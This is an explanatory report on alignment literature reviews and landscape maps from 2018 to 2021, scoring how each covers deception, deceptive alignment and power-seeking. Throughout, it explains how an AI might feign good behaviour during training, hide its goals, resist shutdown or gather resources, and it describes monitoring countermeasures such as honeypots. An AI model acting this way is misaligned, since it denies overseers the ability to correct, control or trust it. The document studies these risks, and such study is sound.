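# Alignment literature reviews and landscape maps, 2018 to 2021

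## What the overviews were and how to tell whether one covers a failure mode

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of it concerns systems far more capable than those of 2018, out of concern that a very capable system with the wrong objective could do irreversible harm. Between 2018 and 2021, people in and around the field wrote several overviews of it: an academic literature review, yearly reviews for donors, a newsletter that sorted papers by topic, and tree diagrams that split "making AI go well" into parts.

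These reviews and maps are community overviews, which people in or near the alignment community wrote mainly for one another. ML-facing problem lists were written to get machine learning researchers at large to take up the problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016, is a prominent example. One claim about the two genres is that community overviews covered deception and power-seeking earlier. Testing that claim requires both publication dates and a careful rule for what counts as coverage, because the field had several names for the same idea and sometimes treated power-seeking as a reason to worry about AI rather than as a problem to work on.

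### The field around 2018

The field was small. Rohin Shah started the weekly Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and it had 889 subscribers a year later, according to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. He estimated that safety, strategy and policy researchers could account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if most such researchers had signed up. They worked at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI, DeepMind, and centres at Berkeley, Oxford and the Australian National University. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connected these organisations' research agendas in a diagram.

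Their papers went onto arXiv, a server where authors post work before or without peer review, but much of the thinking appeared only in forum posts. The team behind the discussion site LessWrong built the Alignment Forum for technical research, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum. It opened as a beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The EA Forum is a community blog for effective altruism, a movement concerned with where money and careers do the most good. It had run since 2014 and relaunched in 2018 with new software and a dedicated team, according to its *Effective Altruism Forum* page.

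Newcomers, researchers and donors used overviews for different purposes. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, wrote that a core goal of the site's design was to make entry easier for new people, and put better introductory content first among the ways to do this. Shah thought his newsletter helped junior people who had no mentor, but his main purpose was to tell working researchers about areas outside their own subfield. He said he did not know how well this worked. Donors wanted to know which organisations produced good research for their budgets, and by 2018 one writer on the EA Forum had tried to answer that question three years in a row.

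These purposes shaped how the overviews were organised. A review for donors naturally goes organisation by organisation, so it can omit a danger that no organisation published on that year, even if the reviewer is very worried about it. A newsletter that summarises papers can likewise omit a danger that no paper addressed. An omission from either is therefore weak evidence about what its author believed.

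### The terms

A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system could cause harm. A small example is a household robot that breaks a vase because its reward didn't account for vases. A threat model is a causal story of how AI leads to catastrophe, and it may chain several failure modes together. For example, companies hand more and more decisions to systems that maximise profit, those systems learn to mislead regulators, and eventually no human institution can correct them.

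*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition of "alignment" in the literature and picked out one by the researcher Paul Christiano as among the simplest with a following. Christiano calls this intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained it as the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. His stock example of misalignment is a system that works towards a world full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition covers an AI's motives but not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its owner prefers them to oranges is still intent aligned. Christiano conceded that "trying" is an imprecise word to apply to software.

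Outer alignment means making the training objective match what people want. Training a policing system to reduce reported crime fails at this because reports can fall without crime falling. Inner alignment means making the objective that the trained system pursues match the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how these two objectives can differ with an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent trying to reach doors and an agent trying to reach red things earn identical rewards and can't be told apart in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent trying to reach red things skilfully goes to those objects instead of the door.

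Reward hacking is scoring well on the specified reward without doing what the designers wanted, as when a cleaning robot that earns points for each load of dirt dumps the dirt out and collects it again. It need not involve deception, in which a system causes its overseers to hold false beliefs because that serves its objective, as when the policing system hides complaints from the officials who supervise it. Deceptive alignment is the narrower case in which a misaligned system behaves well in training so that its developers deploy it or leave it unmodified. An example would be a trading program that obeys the rules for as long as engineers can still retrain it, then diverts funds.

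Power-seeking is the acquisition of resources, influence or protection from shutdown as a means to other goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, which would make power-seeking common. For example, a program that designs drugs and a program that plays chess have unrelated purposes, but each achieves less if someone switches it off. Corrigibility, the opposite disposition, is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

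Deception and power-seeking can occur separately. A system may grab computing power openly, and the policing system may hide complaints merely to keep a number low. An overview can cover only one of them, so each needs its own score.

### Four source texts, 2008 to 2019

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, gave an early general argument for instrumental convergence. By a "drive" Steve Omohundro means a tendency that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show unless their builders counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, applies the argument to a chess-playing robot that picks whatever actions it predicts will best serve its goal. The robot improves its own software because that helps it in every later game. A careless change could alter its goal, so it also works out exactly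 what the goal is and protects it. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It acquires more space, time, energy and matter because these serve almost any goal, and it has no built-in concern for who loses out.

Omohundro admits exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately adopts a taste for retaliation, even at a loss to itself, in order to deter others. The larger limitation is that he assumes a system that has a goal and chooses actions to reach it, without explaining how a training process would produce one. He says he does not care whether the system consists of neural networks or theorem provers.

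The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", from *Superintelligence* (2014), is the classic account of why testing might not catch such a system. Bostrom argues that a weak AI with bad goals has every reason to cooperate, and more so the better it understands its position, so good behaviour in a sandbox does little to distinguish a safe system from a patient dangerous one. The blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) locates the argument in chapter 8, where it answers an obvious criticism of the case for doom. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, spells out the criticism that smarter machines have had fewer accidents for years and the new AI behaves better and better in its sandbox, so it must be safe to release.

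Bostrom warned against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and one of his variants involves no deception. An AI has the final goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, so it does. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it is already too strong to stop, it acts without ever having misled anyone. The treacherous turn is therefore a wider category than deceptive alignment, and a text being scored may mention it without describing deception.

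Christiano's *What failure looks like* (17 March 2019) shifted the worry from a single scheming machine to a whole economy. The first half of the post argues that machine learning widens the gap between what we can achieve on goals that are easy to measure and on goals that are not. For example, trial and error works for persuading someone but not for helping that person find out what is true. Society runs on proxies such as profit and reported safety, which drift away from what people care about, and humans gradually lose control without a single crisis.

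The second half treats training as a search in which developers look through a vast number of possible policies and keep those that perform well. If a policy seeks influence for its own ends and understands the world, it will perform well in training as a way to gain influence, so the search will keep it. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it often is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason to expect it less often is that training modifies successful policies step by step, and might get the goal roughly right before a policy is sophisticated enough to pretend to share it. If influence-seekers do get through, they make themselves useful until a war or a natural disaster leaves people unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. At that point they no longer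 have an incentive to cooperate.

*What failure looks like* describes deception in both halves, but the causes differ. In the first half, systems that optimise a proxy end up creating a false sense of security without having any hidden aim. In the second half, systems look harmless as a strategy. Christiano also remarked that none of the concerns in the post were novel, so March 2019 is the date of an influential statement of the ideas, not of their origin.

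Three months later, in June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for the strategic kind of deception. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Ordinary training is a search of this kind over possible networks. If training produces a network that itself runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced humans, who can plan and sometimes decide to have no children.

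They proposed that deceptive alignment requires three conditions:

1. The mesa-optimizer has an objective that extends across parameter updates, the adjustments by which training changes a network.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

A small grid world shows the incentive. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes and then three deployment episodes, during which nobody modifies the agent. If it heads for B at the first opportunity, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B three times in deployment. The arithmetic is correct,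 but the example assumes that the agent knows all these facts and already has the wrong objective. This thought experiment shows what would be rational for such an agent but not whether training would ever produce one. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether their conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also connects deceptive alignment to earlier terms. It says that deceptive alignment in its most extreme form could lead to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it identifies Christiano's influence-seeking systems with deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. The match with Christiano's systems is not exact, because he wrote that his concern holds whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, whereas a mesa-optimizer is a single trained model. Still, the ideas overlap enough that a 2018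 overview may cover deceptive alignment under an older name. A search for "deceptive alignment" would miss that coverage, because the phrase only came into use in 2019.

### The coverage scale

To compare overviews with problem lists, this report uses its own four-point scale, which grades how one text treats one failure mode. The examples below are invented, and all concern deceptive alignment.

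| Level | Treatment in the text | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | "A robot may find ways to earn its reward without doing the job." (Nothing elsewhere in the text touches on deceptive alignment.) |
| 1 | Mentioned | "Some researchers also worry about deceptive alignment." |
| 2 | Mechanism explained | "A system that knows when training ends has a reason to behave well until then, whatever its goal." |
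| 3 | Listed as a problem with its own heading, box or category | "Problem 4: Deceptive alignment. How can we detect a model that behaves well only to reach deployment?" |

The scale deliberately ranks the level 2 example, which contains no technical labels, above the level 1 example, which contains little else. Counting labels would favor later texts, because the field keeps adding terms, and would penalize a text from early 2018 for not using a term from June 2019. Labels also mislead readers. One commenter on Christiano's post complained that a Vox write-up had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, when the post was about systems that tend to expand their own power and numbers. Christiano never used the phrase "power-seeking" in the post, but he spent half of it explaining the mechanism under its own heading.

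Labels are still useful because a short, stable name helps researchers find earlier work and helps newsletter editors categorize papers. When a text explains an idea without naming it, the comparison records both the explanation and the missing name, but the score depends on whether the text explains the idea.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends on whether the author presents the failure mode as a problem or uses it as a premise. Here is another invented sentence: "Because almost any capable agent will resist shutdown, we must specify its goals correctly." The whole argument depends on power-seeking, but the problem it presents is how to specify goals, and a reader looking for a research topic would choose that one. A failure mode can also have its own heading without being presented as a problem. Everitt and colleagues give convergent instrumental goals a subsection on how to understand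 AGI but leave them out of their clusters of problems. A premise is good evidence of what an author believes, arguably better than a list entry, since people rarely rest an argument on something they doubt. But the distinction can reverse the answer to who covered a failure mode first, because an author writing for insiders may leave power-seeking as a premise they already accept, while an author writing for outsiders has to give it a heading so they can follow the argument.

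The scale has a weakness at the top because its levels reflect prominence as much as depth. A diagram that gives a failure mode its own box with two words in it can score 3, while an essay that explains the same failure mode very well in passing scores 2. A bare box is best read alongside any explanation that comes with it.

Level 0 is the hardest to establish because one sentence can prove a mention, while ruling one out requires reading the whole text, including footnotes and figures. A keyword search is not enough, as Christiano's post illustrates. If only part of a text was read this closely, the comparison reports what that part contains and does not assign a 0.

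## The 2018 AGI safety literature review

Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter wrote the academic review at the Australian National University. They put a long version on arXiv, dated 22 May 2018, and published a nine-page version that year in the survey track of IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as intelligent as people across a broad range of mental work.

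"AGI Safety Literature Review" was intended as an accessible, current collection of references for two kinds of reader: newcomers to AGI safety, and "traditional AI researchers" who might want to know which challenges and designs the safety community was considering. It is a borderline case of a community overview because it was written by people in the field and cites blog posts alongside journal papers, but is also aimed at the same outsiders as the ML-facing problem lists.

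Everitt and colleagues started from an older survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015). *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* collected proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI and sorted them by whether the safeguard sits in society (regulation, for example), outside the AGI (confining it) or inside the AGI (giving it safe motives). The survey began as a technical report, which MIRI published itself because 60 pages and more than 250 references were too much for a journal. In a blog post about that first version, also titled *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala (2013) called it the paper he was proudest of. Everitt and colleagues described the survey as extensive, said the field had grown significantly since, and thanked Kaj Sotala for comments. They replaced its scheme with one that starts from problems and then attaches solutions to them.

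### From agendas to clusters

By 2018 several groups had published research agendas listing the problems they thought worth working on. Everitt and colleagues compared six of these: one associated with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), two from MIRI, and one each from DeepMind, UC Berkeley, and a group led from OpenAI. For three more institutions, including their own, they inferred an agenda from recent publications. Their figure shows the nine agendas as side-by-side boxes, with nearly fifty labels in total, and connects related problems. They wrote that in Berkeley's agenda "the connection to AGI has all but vanished".

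From this comparison they identified seven clusters of problems that they said appeared in multiple agendas. They gave no rule for deciding when two labels refer to the same problem, so the clusters reflect the judgment of three well-informed readers, and another team could have grouped the problems differently.

Value specification, the cluster with by far the most material, asks how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals. One of the examples in the review is a boat-racing program with a subtly wrong reward, which preferred going in circles and crashing into obstacles to winning the race. The main remedy is to have the system learn its reward function from people:

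- In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches an expert and infers what the expert is after. A helicopter controller that learned this way eventually flew better than the pilot it had observed.
- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), human and machine act at the same time, so the human can choose actions for what they teach.
- In learning from preferences, a person compares short video clips of the system's behaviour. A related method needed only 15 minutes of human feedback to teach a program the Atari game Bowling.

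All of these have to account for people not acting rationally. Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one can learn nothing about a person's reward function from their behaviour without some assumption about the kind of irrationality involved. For a system that pursues a nearly right goal too hard, they mention limiting how strongly it optimises or penalising its impact on the world, but add that nobody yet knew how to measure impact.

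Reliability is the problem of building an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. Corrigibility is the problem of building an agent that cooperates when its designers need to fix a mistake. These aims conflict because, by Omohundro's argument about his chess robot, a rational agent protects its utility function (the measure of how much it values each outcome). This is reassuring if the agent's goals are right, but it gives the agent a reason to resist repair if they are wrong.

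Everitt had helped formalise this argument in 2016. It needs three assumptions: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification would change its later behaviour, and the reward function does not itself endorse modification. Common reinforcement learning systems break at least one of these. Q-learning, for example, learns as though the agent will always act optimally, so it does not account for the possibility that someone might change the agent's policy.

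The review lists three main ways to make an agent corrigible. Designers can adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent between being shut down and continuing to run. They can build an agent that behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen, which Armstrong showed is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. Or they can leave the agent uncertain about its reward function, as in CIRL, so that it treats a human's attempt to shut it down as evidence that being off is better. This last method is less reliable when the human is likely to choose badly, because the agent may then ignore the command. Researchers disagreed about whether that behavior was desirable.

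The review covers the other four clusters more briefly. Security concerns adversaries, such as someone who alters an image slightly to make a network misread it. The most promising approach in the review was a tool that had verified the behaviour of networks with 300 nodes in eight layers. Safe learning concerns fatal mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff, which a standard agent may make about a million times. Saunders and colleagues trained a second network to block such actions, which prevented every catastrophe in simple settings but only some in more complex ones. Intelligibility concerns how to build agents whose decisions people can understand. Here the review points to psychological tests for artificial agents and to pictures of what image-recognition networks have learned.

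Under societal consequences, the review covers law, economics, politics and war, and the remedies it lists are policy proposals. Seth Baum favored building social norms among AI researchers over regulating them, because regulated researchers might look for ways around the rules. Others called for a global regulator.

After the clusters comes a list of "less obvious" problems that had received less attention. The arXiv version has five:

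- **Subagents.** An AGI may create helpers, such as copies of itself on other machines, which keep running after someone shuts down the original.
- **Malign belief distributions.** The universal distribution is a mathematical ideal of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis about the world and favours simple ones. Christiano argued in 2016 that such hypotheses often contain simulated agents, and that these agents may have an incentive to influence anyone who bases decisions on the distribution.
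- **Physicalistic decision making.** Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, but a robot is part of the world it acts on.
- **Multi-agent systems.** Many copies of one AI may learn in parallel, and it then becomes unclear what counts as a single agent.
- **Meta-cognition.** An agent that reasons about its own computations can run into logical paradoxes, or may prefer to change the principles by which it chooses.

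The remedies for these problems are mostly theoretical. Functional decision theory addresses agents embedded in their environment, a theory called logical induction addresses an agent's reasoning about its own computations, and some philosophical work addresses rational agency where no clear entity makes the decisions. The review offers no specific remedy for subagents or malign belief distributions. The IJCAI version leaves out meta-cognition.

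### Power-seeking as a premise and as a problem

The review discusses power-seeking in its subsection on convergent instrumental goals, well before the list of problems. Following Omohundro and Bostrom, it lists self-improvement, preservation of the agent and its goals, and resource acquisition, with a sentence on why each would help almost any agent.

Everitt and colleagues noted exceptions to this, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier for others to deal with. They also reported Eric Drexler's objection that an AGI need not be an agent with a goal, because a research process that hands more and more of its work to AI tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing such an agent. In response, they cited the worry, raised by Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, that people will have strong incentives to give their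 tools more general capabilities.

The review later uses this premise again. It says self-improvement could drive an intelligence explosion, in which each upgraded system is better at finding the next upgrade. Self-preservation comes up again under corrigibility, where the review attributes resistance to shutdown and modification directly to the drives it described earlier. So the review does treat one part of power-seeking as a problem, with a heading and several proposed solutions.

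The review does not give resource acquisition the same treatment. It comes closest in its discussion of side effects, which includes Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the earth and everyone on it into paperclips. This is an extreme case of resource acquisition, but the review uses it to illustrate a badly specified goal. The discussion of subagents also comes close, since copies on other machines protect an AGI's work from shutdown. In the review's account, though, the AGI makes the copies to help with its task, and it is accidental that they survive a shutdown.

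On the coverage scale, resistance to shutdown scores 3 and power-seeking as a whole scores 2. Giving power-seeking a 3 as well, on the grounds that corrigibility covers it, seems too generous. A system could accept shutdown whenever asked and still accumulate money and computers until then, and nothing in the corrigibility cluster would address that.

### Near misses on deception

The review's list of problems has no heading for deception, and the body text never uses the word. Several passages describe something close to deception, so the score depends on how strictly one applies the definition, which requires that overseers end up misled.

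Reward corruption is the review's most prominent candidate for deception. A reinforcement learning system may hijack its reward signal, or corrupt the observations its reward function uses to judge it. Corrupted observations mislead only a function inside the machine. If a person were assigning the reward based on the same observations, corrupting them would be deception, but the review does not consider that case.

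An AGI that learns its reward function as it goes may also have an incentive to steer its training data towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. The cited work suggests that cross-checking data from several sources drastically reduces this incentive. A company would use the same precaution against an employee who lies, which shows how close this problem is to deception. But Everitt and colleagues describe a failure of the learning process, not an overseer being deceived.

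Malign belief distributions involve simulated agents inside a hypothesis that have a motive to manipulate others' beliefs, starting with those of the AI that relies on the hypothesis. The idea resembles the mesa-optimizers of 2019, since a search for good predictions produces something with its own aims. The review called it unclear how much the problem would affect any practical agent.

Two more candidates appear only in the arXiv version. One is a passing reference to social manipulation, among the harms AGI might cause even without an intelligence explosion. The wording covers people who use AI to manipulate other people and does not mention overseers. The other is a honeypot meant to catch excessive intelligence, whether or not the system is honest. In AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, death counts as a reward of zero, so an agent whose rewards are all negative would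 prefer death and may destroy itself once it is clever enough to see how. The term "honeypot" ordinarily means bait that exposes misconduct, which one would expect to catch an AI that behaves well only under observation.

The review also describes Arnold and Scheutz's proposal to test an agent continuously on simulated ethics tests, in order to detect misbehaviour before it does significant harm. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an obvious objection, because a patient AI with bad goals would pass such tests. The review doesn't raise this objection, although it cites his *Superintelligence* repeatedly.

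| Failure mode | Treatment in the review | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | "Reward gaming" and "reward corruption" named as subproblems of value specification | 3 |
| Resistance to shutdown | The corrigibility cluster | 3 |
| Power-seeking as a whole | A premise about how AGI will behave | 2 |
| Deception, including deceptive alignment | Near misses only | 0 |

Deception narrowly scores a 0. Only the label "absent supervisor", in DeepMind's box in the figure, might justify a 1. It refers to whether an agent behaves the same when nobody is supervising it. The review does not explain the label, and an agent can fail at this without misleading anyone, for instance if it has learned that penalties occur only when the supervisor is present.

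### Whether the agendas explain the gap

The review's method could excuse its lack of a heading for deception. If the clusters come from other people's agendas, they can contain only topics named in those agendas, and none of the labels in the figure is "deception" or a synonym.

This explains part of the result, but it works poorly for power-seeking. The label "instrumental incentives" came from MIRI's machine learning agenda, and Everitt and colleagues copied it into their figure but never mentioned it in the text on the clusters. They did the same with "absent supervisor". The agendas did include related problems, but these dropped out when Everitt and colleagues grouped the labels.

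Perhaps the review left them out because each appeared in only one agenda, and a cluster was supposed to appear in several. But it did not apply that test strictly. It includes societal consequences as a cluster, though it says only the FLI agenda was broad enough to cover them.

The omission of an AI that feigns good behaviour is even harder to excuse in the list of less obvious problems, because a problem did not have to appear in several agendas to be included there. Malign belief distributions, for example, came from a post on Christiano's blog. The authors defended such esoteric entries by saying that a security mindset guards against anything not guaranteed to go right, and they acknowledged that the biggest safety problem might be one nobody had thought of yet. Feigned good behaviour would have fitted on that list, and they could have cited a well-known book for it.

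The authors' own research may better explain what the review included. The box for their university contains reward and data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification and decision theory. In the arXiv version, each of these has its own heading among the design ideas, and Everitt's earlier papers supply much of the discussion of reward corruption and self-modification. The universal distribution is also a foundation of AIXI. This focus isn't improper, since reviewers write best about what they know, but it makes the lack of a heading for deception weak evidence that the field in 2018 thought deception unlikely. It is better evidence that deception was not yet a standard entry on lists of research problems, since three specialists who set out to collect those entries did not include it.

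### What the earlier survey said about deception

Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described the danger more than three years earlier. Discussing proposals to integrate AGIs into human society through law, trade and something like an upbringing, they objected that an AGI with the wrong goals might "pretend to behave correctly" throughout its socialisation, and might conceal its goals far better than a human could. This has much of the structure of deceptive alignment, in which a system with bad goals behaves well to hide them from a process meant to correct them. However, they did not explain how ordinary training would produce such a system. They wrote in a footnote that *Superintelligence* came out after they first wrote the paper, so they probably did not take the point from Bostrom's chapter on the treacherous turn.

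"AGI Safety Literature Review" considers the idea that competition among AGIs would favour cooperative ones. It counters that a better strategy for an AGI is to appear altruistic while that is useful and act selfishly when it can get away with it. An AGI that became far more powerful than most humans might no longer benefit from treating them well.

"AGI Safety Literature Review" also describes an AGI that manipulates people to avoid a reset, and a question-answering system that shades its answers to get more computing power. It lists countermeasures from a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Overseers could mix questions with known answers in among the real ones, leave tempting resources in places the AGI must not enter (a honeypot in the ordinary sense), or give several different AGIs the same problem and treat inconsistent answers as a possible sign of deception.

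This earns Sotala and Yampolskiy at least a 2 for deception. They also earn at least a 2 for power-seeking, because they explain why agents with many different goals would copy themselves, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

The 2018 review covers deception less well than the survey it set out to update. The change of organizing scheme is a more plausible reason than lack of space, since the arXiv version includes Stoic virtue ethics and a computer game about paperclips. A survey of responses has to cover what could defeat each one, and the natural objection to raising an AGI well, or to confining and monitoring it, is that the AGI could be pretending. The 2018 review no longer has a category for raising AGIs to be good citizens. Confinement gets only a short passage under "Other" in the arXiv version and none in the IJCAI version. With those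 proposals reduced or gone, deception was no longer an obvious objection to anything in the text.

### Carroll's survey of approaches

A shorter survey from December 2018 supports this explanation. Carroll, at UC Berkeley, sorted alignment methods into two families and did not list failures. Value learning methods try to recover an explicit reward function and then optimise it. Imitation-based methods train a system to act as people would want without requiring it to represent what they value. He compared the methods by the kind of training signal they need, their assumptions about the human, their output and how well they would scale, and then recast them all as versions of the CIRL game.

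Carroll described failures as weaknesses of particular methods. For example, humans cannot give near-optimal demonstrations for a robot with ten arms, and optimisation can amplify a small error in a learned reward into a catastrophe. He left out safety problems that arise during learning and warned readers not to treat his selection as a comprehensive view of the field, so a failure mode's absence from his survey is very weak evidence of his opinion of it.

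Carroll still mentioned lying when he described the debate method, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win. He explained that the method relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which would remove the incentive to lie, and he worried that an agent might learn to exploit the human. His treatment of lying scores a 1 because he names the possibility but concentrates on why the method should prevent it. Seven months earlier, Everitt and colleagues had described the same method as a way for two systems to highlight flaws in each other's suggestions, without mentioning lying. Carroll said even less about power-seeking, remarking only that complex behaviours nobody demonstrated could emerge as instrumental goals, which scores a 1 at most.

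## The annual literature and charity reviews, 2018 to 2021

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum who had been surveying the field for donors since 2016, soon reviewed the literature review by Everitt and colleagues. He was glad to see someone else attempt one, and thought it would help newcomers find references and might raise the field's status. He expected it to offer little to people who already knew the field, because it didn't engage with any of the arguments in depth.

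Larks began his series with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, and wrote further editions for 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The reviews contain many verdicts, and each was meant to help donors decide which AI safety organisations to fund. Larks, who worked in institutional investment, compared his role to that of a securities analyst and to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

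### How Larks compared organisations

Larks read what each organisation had published that year, judged it, and compared it with the organisation's budget to get a sense of average cost-effectiveness. He also estimated how urgently each one needed money. In 2019 he divided its cash and pledged funding by its budget for the following year. MIRI had about $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million, so it had enough for 1.4 years. Ought, a small San Francisco group that studied how to break hard questions into easy ones, had enough for 0.7 years.

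In the 2018 edition he admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had subjectively weighed productivity against resources. He wrote his own donation decisions in rot13, a letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

In one of those decisions, Larks considered the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) roughly comparable, since both mostly wrote about strategy and covered several threats to humanity's survival. CSER had an annual budget of about $1 million, while GCRI had spent around $140,000 in 2018. Larks wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less in total, so he donated to GCRI.

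CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thanked him in the comments and listed 14 publications that the review had missed from that period. Several were about biodiversity or animal cognition and would probably not have swayed a donor worried about AI. But the review's verdict depended on CSER's total output, so the omissions made it less reliable.

### What he read and what he left out

In 2018 and 2019 Larks said he focused on papers "rather than outreach or other activities", partly because papers are easier to measure and it is hard to know whom to credit for growing public interest in AI safety. He also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work did this better than popular or political campaigning.

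Larks concentrated on AI and covered other existential risks only briefly. He gave little weight to work on self-driving cars, unemployment and algorithmic bias unless it bore on more advanced AI. He read work by people outside the organisations last, if he had time. When a reader asked why the 2018 edition left out Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpreting neural networks, he replied that he had no principled reason, that it wasn't really his field and that he had run out of time.

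Larks also mostly left out papers he thought were bad. He disliked this convention because it leaves each reader to discover separately that a paper is weak, but he followed it and told readers so. A paper may therefore be missing from these reviews because he had not found it, had no time for it, considered it off topic or thought it was poor.

Larks disclosed other limits of his reviews. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI, and in 2018 he had friends at most of the larger organisations he reviewed. He generally had not checked the proofs in the papers. In 2019 he wrote that, as a non-expert, he found "wordy" papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones, although he thought the technical ones were much more valuable. He relied mainly on public information and knew that a lot of discussion took place in private documents he couldn't see.

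MIRI made this last limit worse late in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default. If it was studying deception privately, no review of its publications could have shown it. Larks saw good reasons for secrecy, but pointed out that an organisation with nothing to show might say the same thing. He had donated to MIRI for many years but declined to give in 2018 and 2019.

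### How the editions changed

The 2018 and 2019 editions each have headings for 18 organisations and summarise roughly ninety publications. The 2019 edition dropped the Australian National University, Google Brain, the Foresight Institute and Convergence Analysis. It added four others, including AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research programme, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank in Washington.

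In the 2019 edition, Larks moved most of his discussion of method from the front to near the end and tagged each publication so that readers could find all the work on one topic. He called the 19 tags "un-scientifically-chosen". They include research programmes ("Agent Foundations"), methods ("CIRL"), subjects ("Politics") and kinds of document ("Overview"), but no failure modes. He seems to have known that the tags were no substitute for a map of the problems, because he sent readers who wanted to contribute technically to an overview by Jacob Steinhardt that was organised by topic.

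Larks also added a section on three funders that distribute other people's money. In 2018 he thought a year's worth of financial reserves was plenty for an organisation. A commenter objected that an organisation with one annual fundraiser would then come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks agreed that 18 months might be fairer and used that figure in 2019.

The 2020 and 2021 editions had the same purpose and compared output with budgets in the same way. Larks had always tried to include papers from the previous December, because he published before the year ended. By 2021 he gave the period as 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021.

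### Deception and power-seeking inside the summaries

A review arranged by organisation mentions failure modes only within summaries, which are grouped by the author's employer. Because it has no headings for problems, a score of 3 on the coverage scale is almost impossible. The 2018 and 2019 editions score as follows.

| Failure mode | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0 | 1 |
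| Power-seeking | 1 | 2 |

In 2018 deception came up mainly in proposals to prevent it. Larks compared the debate method to two very capable legal teams arguing before a simple but trusted jury. This comparison scores a 1, like Carroll's account of debate, because lying appears only as something the method should remove. Larks also described a design for a question-answering AI that earns reward only when its answer is checked automatically and then deleted, so it gains nothing by manipulating the people who would have read it.

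None of the 2018 summaries describes a system that behaves well in training in order to reach deployment. The closest is a single sentence about Daniel Filan's blog post on how to identify agents. Larks said that identifying them mattered because "we don't want to accidentally create agents". About six months later, Hubinger and colleagues published their account of how training might create them by accident.

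Larks wrote just as little about power-seeking in 2018. He listed interruptibility among the problems that DeepMind had built test environments for. He also found DeepMind's success at protein folding significant because people had long imagined solving protein folding as a step between a self-improving AI and a "singleton", a single agent that controls the world, and he wrote as if readers already knew this scenario.

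Larks had an obvious opportunity to explain deceptive alignment in the 2019 edition, where he reviewed "Risks from Learned Optimization" and called it excellent. He defined a mesa-optimizer as "a sub-agent of an optimizer that is itself an optimizer", and compared it to a subsidiary rewarded for its own profits, or to humans produced by evolution. He mentioned that diverse environments make mesa-optimizers more likely and that the paper distinguishes several kinds of misalignment.

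This summary omits deceptive alignment, the part of the paper with the most alarming consequences, so on its own it scores 0 for deception. A donor who read only this entry would learn that training can produce a system with its own objective, but not that the system might hide that objective. The term "sub-agent" is also misleading, since Hubinger and colleagues meant the trained network itself.

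The 2 for deception comes from Larks's summary of "What failure looks like". In a few lines, he explains why Christiano's influence-seeking algorithms hide at first and when they would stop hiding. He doesn't mention training there, so this is not quite an account of deceptive alignment.

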